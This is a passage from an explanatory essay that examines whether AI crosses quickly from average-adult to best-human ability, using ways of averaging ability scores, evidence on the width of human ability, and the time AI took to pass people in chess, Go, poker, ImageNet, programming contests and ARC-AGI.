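| Mathematics | 50 | 50 |
| Language | 50 | 50 |
| Visual reasoning | 50 | 50 |
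| Memory | 40 | 50 |
| Minimum | 40: below average | 50: average |
| Mean | 50: average | 52: above average |
| Maximum | 60: above average | 60: above average |

If we judge the AI by its weakest ability, improving its memory lifts it from below average to average. If we judge it by the mean of its abilities, it goes from average to slightly above, and if we judge it by its strongest ability, it doesn't improve. Another ten points in memory would add two more points to the mean but nothing to the minimum, because three other abilities are still at 50.

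Using the minimum as the standard would require an AI to score at least 50 in all five abilities. That would rule out weak spots, but most adults would fail it. If the abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 32 would be at or above average in all of them. The real share is higher because people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, one adult in six would meet the standard. The typical adult's lowest score would be about 42 and the highest about 58, which is almost as uneven as our imaginary AI.

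Real AI is much more uneven than that, which can make a big jump possible. Imagine an AI that scores 40 in memory and 90 in everything else. Only about one person in 32,000 scores 90 on a given test. If we judge this AI by its lowest score, it is below average, and improving its memory alone could raise it to 90. Its mean score is already 80, and the same improvement would add only ten points.

The argument works best for this kind of AI. But the improvement in memory is five standard deviations, and the example doesn't show that this would be easy to achieve. Khoja and Hiscott think fixing GPT-5's missing memory will require a research breakthrough about as significant as the one behind the first "reasoning" models of 2024. They expect ordinary engineering to fix most of GPT-5's other weaknesses.

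The total score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 earned 90 per cent of the available points in four abilities (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning) and 35 per cent in the other six. Its total could reasonably be near 90 if the weights strongly favoured academic skills, or near 35 if they favoured memory and perception. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all ten equally to reward breadth, and they concede that other choices would be reasonable. They also warn that an AI could score 90 in total and still be crippled by having no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

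Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because it lets brilliance in one ability make up for total failure in another. He uses a family of averages that includes both the ordinary mean and the minimum:

Score = (average of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s* is the score in each ability. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. Lowering *p* makes weak abilities count for more, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. At *p* = 0, where the formula would require dividing by zero, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

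| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

(The 58 per cent comes from an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*.) Fourati prefers the last row, where GPT-5 scores 24 per cent. As support, he cites GPT-5's score of about 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a newer set of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because the percentage on any test depends on how hard its questions are.

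His figures also depend on how he treats zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. We can't use a memory test to determine which small number is the right replacement. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 40 per cent instead of 16.

Fourati also imagines a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent in memory storage. With the final published scores, this change would raise the ordinary mean only from 57 to 60 per cent, but it would raise the geometric mean from about 15 to 54 and the harmonic mean from almost zero to 49. The apparent size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on which mean is used.

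### Can a single scale rank people and machines?

Some writers reject combining the scores at all. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in 2017 that calling a machine smarter than humans is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider any single scale arbitrary. They call AI "strange intelligence" and expect its mix of strengths and weaknesses to remain unlike a person's as it improves.

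The philosopher Susan Schneider calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because their abilities are so uneven. She warns that anyone who expects an AI that acts just like a person to arrive before superintelligence might be caught off guard. To produce such an AI, developers would have to make current systems worse at what they do best.

Someone who defends a single scale of intelligence could answer that an AI must still pass through human level on the way up, just as a climber must pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit by any route. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this for mountains, but say that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

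Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against judging an AI by its strangest mistakes. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. Likewise, an agent that overlooks an email could still be highly capable overall. They are equally critical of inferring broad ability from a high IQ score.

A single scale can describe a broad trend even if it describes today's systems badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that combining abilities into one number loses a lot of information to the extent that the abilities are only weakly correlated. But many abilities seem to rise together among AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found that a variety of AI capabilities are highly correlated with the computing power used in training.

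GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten abilities and higher in seven, so we can call GPT-5 more capable whatever positive weight we give each ability.

We can't say the same about GPT-5 and an average adult, who would beat it at remembering last week's meeting and lose to it at calculus, so which of them scores higher depends on the weights given to each ability. A single scale can therefore show that AI is improving, but not the date on which it reaches the average adult's level. This is a serious problem for an argument that starts from that date. AI could pass the average adult in mathematics years before it does so in memory, and by the time it caught up in memory, it might already be better than the best human at mathematics.

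## How wide is the range of human ability?

The argument's second premise is that the best human is only a little more able than the average adult. Both sides can cite measurements. On some measures the most able people outperform the least able by a factor of two or three, and on others by ten or more. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured and whom they left out.

### A factor of two or three

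The main numerical evidence for a narrow range is about ninety years old. David Wechsler, who later created the IQ test that ChatGPT took, wrote *The Range of Human Capacities* (Wechsler, 1935) to find out how far the most able people exceed the least able.

According to the psychologist William Stephenson's (1936) review of *The Range of Human Capacities*, Wechsler gathered about ninety large studies, each with about 200 to nearly 100,000 people. For every 1,000 people ranked by result, he divided the 999th result by the 2nd. He left out the highest and lowest because extreme cases are unreliable, and he avoided standard deviations because hardly any of his data followed the normal curve.

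| Measure | Ratio of 999th person to 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

Two of these rows are meaningless as ratios. The IQ ratio depends on the publisher's choice of 100 for the average. Wechsler must have calculated the body temperature ratio in Fahrenheit or Celsius, whose zero points are arbitrary, because a ratio of 1.04 in kelvins would make some people about 12 degrees hotter than others.

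Suppose, though, that mental ability does have a true zero and that people differ in it by a factor of two or three, as they do in card sorting. If ability follows the normal curve, the 2nd and 999th people are each about three SDs from the average, so

Ratio = (1 + 3σ) / (1 − 3σ)

where σ is the SD as a fraction of the average. A ratio of 2 gives an SD of 11 per cent of the average, and a ratio of 3 gives 17 per cent. The most able of eight billion people, 6.3 SDs up, would then have between 1.7 and 2.05 times the average adult's ability. Even on the evidence most favourable to the premise, AI would have to improve by 70 to 105 per cent to get from average to best. That is modest only if the scale goes very much higher.

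Stephenson admired the book but doubted that such small ratios would hold for mental abilities. He cited an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 students a year as part of its entrance examination. The 2nd person from the bottom scored 50 and the 999th scored 400, a ratio of 8. He thought that a wider mix of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds, and that a longer exam would also increase it. He wrote that "all depends" on what one counts as a unit.

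Stephenson was also wary of how neat Wechsler's numbers were. Wechsler had once suggested that people differ by a factor of at most *e*, the mathematical constant equal to about 2.718. The ratios in his book clustered around powers of 1.26, and Stephenson wondered whether Wechsler was again looking for perfection.

Wechsler's choice of abilities also favoured small ratios. They included tapping, stringing discs, running 60 metres and memory span, and nearly everybody has some ability in each. He couldn't have applied his method to calculus, because the second-lowest scorer in a thousand would get zero, and calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. His samples were selective as well. The height figure comes from 96,239 American soldiers. AI Impacts estimates that people commonly differ in height by a factor of about 1.5, and by a factor of about four at the extremes.

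Wechsler's biggest omission was at the top of the range. He stopped at the 999th person in a thousand, which leaves out the differences among the best eight million people alive today, the ones that separate a very clever person from Einstein. He believed that geniuses have only slightly more capacity than other superior people, but that this slight advantage makes a vast difference to what they produce.

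### A factor of ten or more

People who think the range is wide usually point to achievements. AI Impacts lists several examples:

| Evidence | What it measures | Size of the gap | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shockley's study of research laboratories (1957) | Scientific output | The top researchers often produced at least ten times as much as the bottom ones | Everyone who never became a researcher |
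| Comparisons of programmers | Productivity | About tenfold, but disputed | Everyone who doesn't program |
| One year's Putnam competition | Points for solving hard mathematics problems | A third of entrants scored 0 and one scored 100 | Everyone who didn't enter, including nearly all average adults |
| Chess ratings | Results against other players | From about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for the world champion | Everyone who doesn't play |

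None of these samples represents the adult population. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the full range is even wider, since people who work in a demanding field are mostly above average. That inference is reasonable for the skills themselves, because a random adult would produce less physics research than the least productive physicist. It is less convincing for general mental ability, because AI Impacts concedes that the gaps may come from learning, non-mental qualities or a mixture of unrelated skills.

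Shockley's result is the strongest evidence against the premise, because his least productive researchers were the most numerous. The typical researcher was therefore near the bottom of the range and far below the top. But Shockley measured output, and if output rises steeply with ability, a slightly better scientist might produce ten times as much. His result fits Wechsler's theory of genius and a wide range of ability equally well.

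An excellent mathematics student and an average adult might both score zero on the Putnam competition, so the scores can't show how far apart their mathematical abilities are.

Chess ratings don't have this problem. A beginner rated 2,000 Elo points below the world champion could expect to score about one point in 100,000 games between them. But people still disagree about how to compare rating gaps. In the online debate about the human range, one participant guessed that the weakest human is 1,000 points below the median and that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is 1,850 points above it. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the median player would be favored over the weakest by about 316 to 1, and Carlsen over the median player by about 42,000 to 1. The participant divided the second figure by the first and concluded that the upper gap is more than 100 times as large.

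One critic accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. A player 1,000 Elo points above the median is good, but another 1,000 points would put that player above Carlsen. The upper gap, from the median player to Carlsen, is therefore less than twice the lower one, although it was said to be 100 times as large. Measured in Elo points, it is 1.85 times as large.

The opponent's method is better for placing people on a line, because the gaps on a line have to add up. It still puts the median player closer to the weakest human than to Carlsen. Both calculations rely on guesses about people who have never had a rating.

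### Tasks that only geniuses can do

The participant who compared Carlsen with the median player also listed things the median human can't do at all, such as inventing general relativity before 1920 or solving the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Another participant called this circular. These tasks are by definition at or beyond the limit of human ability, so the median human would fail them however narrow the range was.

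On an imaginary scale of ability, a mouse might score 100, a chimpanzee 500, an average person 905 and a genius 910, and every task would require some minimum score.

| Level the task requires | Mouse | Chimpanzee | Average person | Genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 700 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 908 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

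The average person does no better than a mouse on the hardest task and as well as the genius on the other two, although the human range is five points wide whichever tasks are used for the comparison.

People rarly hold contests in things that everybody or nobody can do. The tasks we think of as tests of intelligence therefore tend to be ones that the most able humans can do and the least able can't, which makes the human range look as wide as possible. Wechsler's choice of tasks had the opposite bias, because he needed abilities that even the second-least able person in a thousand had.

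The participant who had made the list accepted the objection but suggested looking at research in general instead of particular discoveries. A median adult might contribute something to mathematical research, but probably much less than a top mathematician. This avoids choosing a task because only one person has ever done it, but it doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because research may still require a minimum level of ability that most people fall just short of.

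A fairer method would be to choose tasks without considering who can do them, for example by sampling everything that people do in a day. Recognising faces, following a conversation and finding the way home would then count as much as physics, and most adults would look very similar in ability. But predicting when AI will transform physics still requires looking at tasks that few people can do. On those tasks, the gap between average and best matters even if it would be tiny on a neutral scale.

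### Training and innate ability

Practice explains much of the range in chess, programming and mathematics. A thousand years ago the median adult couldn't read or do written arithmetic. In countries with good schools the median adult now can, though the brain's basic design hasn't changed. The gap between an untrained adult and a chess grandmaster reflects years of study more than differences in innate ability.

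Wechsler's ratios don't separate potential from achievement either. *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, from the psychologist Turkheimer's Genetics and Human Agency project, points out that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean present ability. In ordinary speech, the capacity of a car's boot is how much luggage it could hold, not how much is in it now. Stephenson thought that most people with good intelligence and sound training could reach high levels in mathematics or physics, so he believed that potential varied much less than achievement.

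One way to reduce the effect of training is to give everybody a new task and measure how quickly they learn it. A participant in the online debate found a 1960s psychology paper that did this for several species, using the oddity problem. In its easiest version, the animal sees three objects, two of them identical, and has to learn to choose the odd one, usually for a food reward (Thomas 2019, *Oddity*).

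Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The participant concluded that the gap between the best and worst humans is about as large as the gap between the worst humans and monkeys. This is correct if the gaps are measured as differences, which are 622 and 710 trials. The human gap is much larger if they are measured as ratios, because the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the monkeys needed 1.9 times as many as the children.

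Neither calculation is much evidence for or against the second premise. The "worst humans" here are small children, so the gap may mostly reflect age. The four figures also don't include an average adult, the argument's starting point.

Trial counts also depend heavily on the set-up. Noble and Thomas's *Oddity learning in the squirrel monkey* describes an experiment in which all four monkeys learned a simple oddity problem within 61 trials, fewer than half as many as the best humans needed in the other experiment. On a more complex version, the three monkeys that reached the required standard took a median of 800 trials. In Thomas and Frost's *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (1983), four monkeys trained on ten practice problems averaged 9 trials on one problem and 109 on another, where the odd object differed only slightly in size.

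Training can also affect performance on a new task. Thomas and Frost discuss a 1968 experiment on a harder version of the oddity problem, in which the matching objects shared only some of their features. Only subjects that had already practised oddity problems reached the required standard. In an earlier experiment on this kind of task, all the subjects reached it. Apes took 530 to 640 trials and monkeys took 940 to 2,060, so the slowest monkey needed more than twice as many as the fastest.

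Differences in eyesight also complicate comparisons of learning ability between species. In a related test, animals learn to use the result of their first choice between two objects to choose correctly the second time. Thomas reports that rhesus monkeys chose correctly 85 per cent of the time after 400 problems, while rats managed only 55 per cent after 1,800. The psychologist J. M. Warren first suggested using this test to compare species' learning ability, but later decided that the results mostly reflected how well each species could see. When Thomas and a colleague gave rats scented ping-pong balls, the rats averaged 87 per cent on their second attempts in the later problems, which compared well with a chimpanzee's results on visual tests.

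Hayes (1962) regretted the "disturbing lack of a single set of operations" for measuring intelligence across species. He hoped researchers would eventually be able to compare the gap between a rat and a monkey with the gap between the least intelligent people and geniuses. Yudkowsky's drawing depends on this comparison, and the oddity experiments can't provide it.

### Why similar brains can perform so differently

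Without such a measurement, the case for a narrow range depends mainly on the similarity of human brains. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that this similarity reveals very little about how hard it would be to improve an AI. She imagines a yard of similar-looking rocket cars, some of which go hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move. A mechanic might fix a slow one in an afternoon, because it has a broken fuel tank but already contains nearly all the design work needed for high speed. An inventor whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour can't expect such quick success, because much of that design work is still to be done.

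Grace suggests that many differences between human minds could be breakages of this kind. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them because their carriers leave fewer descendants. The number of harmful mutations in the population levels off when selection removes them as fast as new ones appear.

Here is how that could work with invented numbers. Each child gets, on average, one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and each such mutation reduces its carrier's number of descendants by 1 per cent. If people carry *n* of these mutations on average, selection removes 0.01*n* per person in each generation. Removals balance new mutations when 0.01*n* = 1, so the average person carries 100. By chance, some people carry about 70 and others about 130, with an SD of 10. If each mutation lowered IQ by 1.5 points, this variation alone would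 produce the familiar SD of 15 points.

The calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain. We would see the same range of ability whether improving on the best human were easy or almost impossible. Grace allows one exception, which is that human differences would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation closely matched the difficulty of designing a slightly better mind.

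Her argument doesn't prove that the human range is wide, and it also weakens the inference that AI must improve slowly because people differ so much. To learn more, we'd need to know why people differ. For example, according to AI Impacts, if people became substantially smarter by using more energy to think, this would suggest that making an AI bigger could greatly improve it.

Scott Alexander finds Grace's theory incomplete. In his Slate Star Codex essay, he asks why, regardless of the effect of mutations, the gap between an average person and Einstein isn't still trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. He considers three other explanations for why the human range looks so wide when AI crosses it.

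One explanation is that human brains aren't built for tasks like chess. The brain performs difficult calculations whenever someone catches a ball, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child whose powerful gaming computer runs only Minecraft, so the child has to build a calculator out of blocks in the game. Weak chess players might be using a tiny part of their brain's power and strong ones a much larger part, so the wide range in chess ability may depend more on how much of that power people can use than on how much they have.

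Driving counts against this explanation. Drivers rely on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do, so by this account people should be nearly equal at driving. Yet in 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers. That suggested a wide human range even on a task that suits the brain.

Another possibility is that AI is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that its overall performance falls within the human range. A self-driving car has excellent reflexes but may handle ice badly. Alexander accepts this but is surprised that the average falls inside the human range so often. A reader replied that people only bother to compare humans with computers where both have a chance, so they don't hold contests between accountants and spreadsheets.

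Alexander's last explanation is that humans are so far beyond other animals that there is plenty of room for variation within our species. A person with many harmful mutations could be far less able than Einstein and still far more intelligent than a chimpanzee. He compares this to blue whales, which are so much bigger than everything else that two of their subspecies differ more in absolute size than a bacterium and an elephant do.

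He looks for support in brain measurements, but they don't settle the matter. The encephalisation quotient, which adjusts brain size for body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee in absolute terms (5 against 2), but smaller as a ratio (a factor of 3 against 5).

Among 46 American men of European descent, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres (cc). Alexander considers this 450 cc difference about the same as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's, but by his own figure of 275 to 500 cc for chimpanzees, that gap is 550 to 775 cc. He also warns that volume is a very weak guide to intelligence, and that most harmful mutations probably make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

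If this explanation is correct, the second premise is false, and an AI that improved steadily would take a long time to get from average to Einstein. But Alexander also suggested that greatly increasing intelligence might be easy once the basic design works, because evolution produced humans from ape-like ancestors in a short time. He compared this to a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He noted that AI progress hadn't been this easy so far, since better chess programs and self-driving cars had taken a lot of work. If it ever became this easy, AI could cross even a very wide human range quickly.

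## How long has AI taken to pass from ordinary to best human performance?

AI has taken from about one year to about fifty to go from ordinary to best human performance, depending on the task and who counts as ordinary. If Yudkowsky's drawing is right, a machine should take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and then cross it quickly. Some of the cases below fit that pattern, but the board games show the opposite pattern.

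### Board games

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long AI needs to get from a normal person's level to Einstein's, and looked first at chess, which has the best records. The human range in chess runs from a beginner's 800 Elo points to Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, the highest rating any person had reached by 2020. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a machine played at about 800 in 1957, the year of the first complete chess program. The program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 in 2006. AI therefore took 49 years to cross the human range, gaining an average of 43 points a year.

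The end date is more reliable than the start date. The rating of 800 comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to have given a source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1,000 by about 1950. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts doesn't use that date because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

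The time AI took to pass the best humans at chess looks shorter when measured from the average player, who is rated about 1,500. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a Swedish rating list on which the best chess computer of 1984 was rated 1,631. On the same list, the program Shredder 9 passed the best humans in 2005, 21 years later. Research machines had passed 1,500 before 1984, so the progression from average to best took at least 21 years. The average adult hardly plays chess and is probably closer to a beginner than to the average player.

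In Go, AI took at least 30 years to get from beginner level to beating the best human player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The early evidence is poor because programs didn't play in tournaments and so had no ratings. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October DeepMind had a new version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points.

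Those 363 points came in five months. Chess programs, at their average pace, needed more than eight years to gain as many. Elo points in different games aren't the same unit, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation. A strong player of both games offered one in a comment on the Slate Star Codex essay. Chess programs improved steadily because they were limited mainly by how many moves ahead a processor could search, and processors improved steadily. Searching a few moves ahead helps much less in Go, where a few misplaced stones can decide a large area 40 turns later. Go programs therefore needed better algorithms, and they improved suddenly when researchers found some.

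Draughts took about 38 years, from 1956 to 1994. The first program ran in 1951, and Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a better one on television in 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats Samuel's program as at least beginner level, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points when shareholders saw it play. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook took the title without winning a match against him, so 1994 marks rough equality at best.

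In chess and draughts, programs spent far longer inside the human range than below it. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, and draughts programs took about five years to reach that level. Yudkowsky's drawing shows the reverse. The comparison is a little unfair to him, though, because programmers supplied the rules and a way of representing the board. The programs therefore didn't have to start from the level of a mouse, which can't play chess at all.

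### StarCraft, poker and image recognition

StarCraft is a real-time war game in which players can't see everything their opponent does. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, counts about 21 years from beginner to high professional level, although his dates, 1998 and 2018, are 20 years apart. The first date rests on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought that a program able to beat a new player had been possible since the game came out. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won five games to none against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who seems to have finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit.

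AlphaStar's win over the 13th-best player did not take it past the very best players, and even this win is disputed. Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) describes complaints that AlphaStar won because it could give commands faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa thinks these complaints are mostly correct. With a strict limit on how fast it could give commands, AlphaStar would have taken longer to move through the human range.

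Poker is one of the few games with a record of AI progress that starts from the average player. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that in limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, a program called Loki played "better than average" in 1997. Cepheus, from the same university, became unbeatable 18 years later, in 2015. The games differed slightly, since Loki faced several opponents and Cepheus only one. Developers also tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals, so "better than average" is a loose description. The final step past professionals was quick in no-limit hold 'em, where players choose how much to bet. Professionals finished slightly ahead of a program called Claudico in 2015 and lost heavily to its successor in 2017.

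Image recognition took only three years. In the ImageNet challenge, a system sees a photograph and gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories it belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a test on five of the researchers' friends, in which the middle scorer got 81 per cent right. A neural network called AlexNet got 84.7 per cent in 2012. Another network got 95.5 per cent in 2015, slightly more than the 94.9 per cent scored by a person who had learned many of the categories and practised on several hundred images.

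Both human milestones are unreliable. The best of the five friends scored 89 per cent, higher than AlexNet, and nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice, because people don't compete at this task. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead treats the practised person as average. It sets beginner level at about twice that person's error rate and superhuman level at half that rate, and finds that AI went from beginner to superhuman between 2013 and 2017.

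Progress on ImageNet fits Yudkowsky's drawing. AI Impacts traces image classification back to at least 1998, so AI took more than 14 years to reach an untrained person's level and 3 more to pass a practised person's.

### Programming and mathematics contests

General-purpose systems have crossed parts of the human range faster than the game-playing programs did. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and gives competitors a rating similar to Elo. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave the model a rating of 392, which put it in the bottom 5 per cent of competitors. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI gave these figures for later models:

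| Model | Announced | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1,258 | 62 |
| o3 | December 2024 | 2,724 | 99.8 |

OpenAI's models went from slightly above the typical competitor to the top 0.2 per cent in three months, but they were still about 1,300 points below the best human, who was rated about 4,000. They had gained 2,332 points in the 21 months since GPT-4, or about 111 a month. At that pace, they would have needed another year to match the best human.

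At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025, teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11. OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit, and Google DeepMind's solved 10. The finals are only open to students, so OpenAI's result doesn't prove that its system was better than the best adult programmers.

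In mathematics, the usual test is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with a maximum score of 42. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 in July 2024, one point below a gold medal and well above the typical contestant. Unlike the pupils, the systems had people translate the problems into a formal language and took up to three days on some of them. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35, enough for gold, using the original wording and keeping to the pupils' time limit. Five pupils had perfect scores, so AI had not yet matched the best humans. By September 2026, AI had solved almost all the research problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, and school problems were too easy to test it well.

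The average adult would solve no problems at either contest, so GPT-4 was already above average at programming in 2023, even though it was among the weakest competitors on Codeforces.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests suit the argument better, because ordinary people can do them. Members of the public averaged 60 per cent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed the human average in February 2026 with about 69 per cent, and by July 2026 the best AI score was above 90 per cent.

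We can't say when AI passed the best human on these puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, made sure that at least two people had solved every puzzle. People can therefore score 100 per cent as a group, but we can't infer from this what the best individual would score.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. Players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all the games, while the best AI model at release scored less than 1 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July.

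In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work.

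| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The figures in brackets are the cost of each run. Runs with more effort cost less because Astra finished each game in fewer actions. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

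The harness also made a big difference to an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same two aids, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. With them, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9 per cent score to the harness. That is only partly right, because on the Standard harness Astra still scored twice as much as Opus 5 had six weeks earlier. The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies, but there is a good case for using the 99.9 per cent figure to compare a model with people, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

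TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, was the first to reach 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a gain of 37 points over the best Standard score but only 0.1 over the best Provider Adapter score. Its progress on office work looks more ordinary. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI said it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional assignments.

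### Crossing times compared

"Ordinary" means something different in almost every row of this table, so the first column gives the starting point. Empty cells mean there is no comparable figure for the best human.

| Task and starting point | Ordinary level | Best human level | Years between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, beginner | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | AI Impacts |
| Chess, average player | 1984 or earlier | 2005 | 21 or more | *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* |
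| Go, beginner | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | 30 or more | Grace |
| Draughts, beginner | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | AI Impacts |
| StarCraft, beginner | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | 20 | Korzekwa |
| Limit poker, average player | 1997 | 2015 | 18 | *AI Performance on Human Tasks* |
| ImageNet, untrained person | 2012 | 2015 (one practised person) | 3 | AI Impacts |
| Programming, typical competitor | September 2024 | September 2025 (best student team) | 1 | OpenAI |
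| Mathematical Olympiad, typical contestant | July 2024 or earlier | After July 2025 | More than 1 | Google DeepMind |
| ARC-AGI-2, average person tested | February 2026 | | | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3, median person tested | September 2026 | | | ARC Prize |

### Why years are a poor measure of distance

A crossing time depends on how fast AI was improving as well as on how far it had to go. AI developers in 2025 had far more computing power and money than those of 1957, so this table doesn't show that the human range is fifty times as wide in chess as in programming.

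The chess machine at the top of the 1984 list ran at 4 MHz, and the one that passed the best humans in 2005 ran at 1,200 MHz. That is a 300-fold increase, or about eight doublings. Grace estimates that each doubling of hardware makes a chess program 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, so eight doublings would add 240 to 480 points. The actual gain was at least 1,200. Better software and chips that did more work per cycle must account for the rest. If effective compute now grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 300-fold increase takes two and a half years instead of 21.

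Research effort has changed even more. Christopher Strachey wrote the 1951 draughts program in his spare time. In 2026, just running Astra through ARC-AGI-3 once at maximum effort cost $26,098. Draughts programs might have improved much faster if a large company had made them its main business.

Ceilings on tests also hide how far AI has surpassed people. OpenAI's system beat the best ICPC team by one problem in a contest of only twelve. About 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, so small differences between high scores mean little. In draughts, AI reached the limit of possible play in 2007, when researchers worked out how either side can always force a draw.

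The choice of tasks also biases the table. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as a response to an AI Impacts prompt about "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans". A task where AI entered the human range decades ago but still hasn't mastered the skill has no end date, so it drops out, and the remaining crossings are shorter on average than in a fair sample. Arithmetic drops out too, because computers mastered it almost at once and few people think of it as a case worth studying.

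Recent tests tend to understate how long AI took to improve. ARC Prize releases a harder test whenever AI masters the last one, so every new test starts with very low scores. The six months AI took to go from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 don't include the years of work on reasoning before the test existed.

### Do the crossings support the claim?

In 2015 Grace saw the board games as evidence against a sudden jump. She argued that a general AI might combine many narrow skills, each crossing the human range slowly and at a different time, so its overall performance would also rise slowly. Machine translation and self-driving cars seemed to her to be improving gradually too. These histories changed Scott Alexander's mind.

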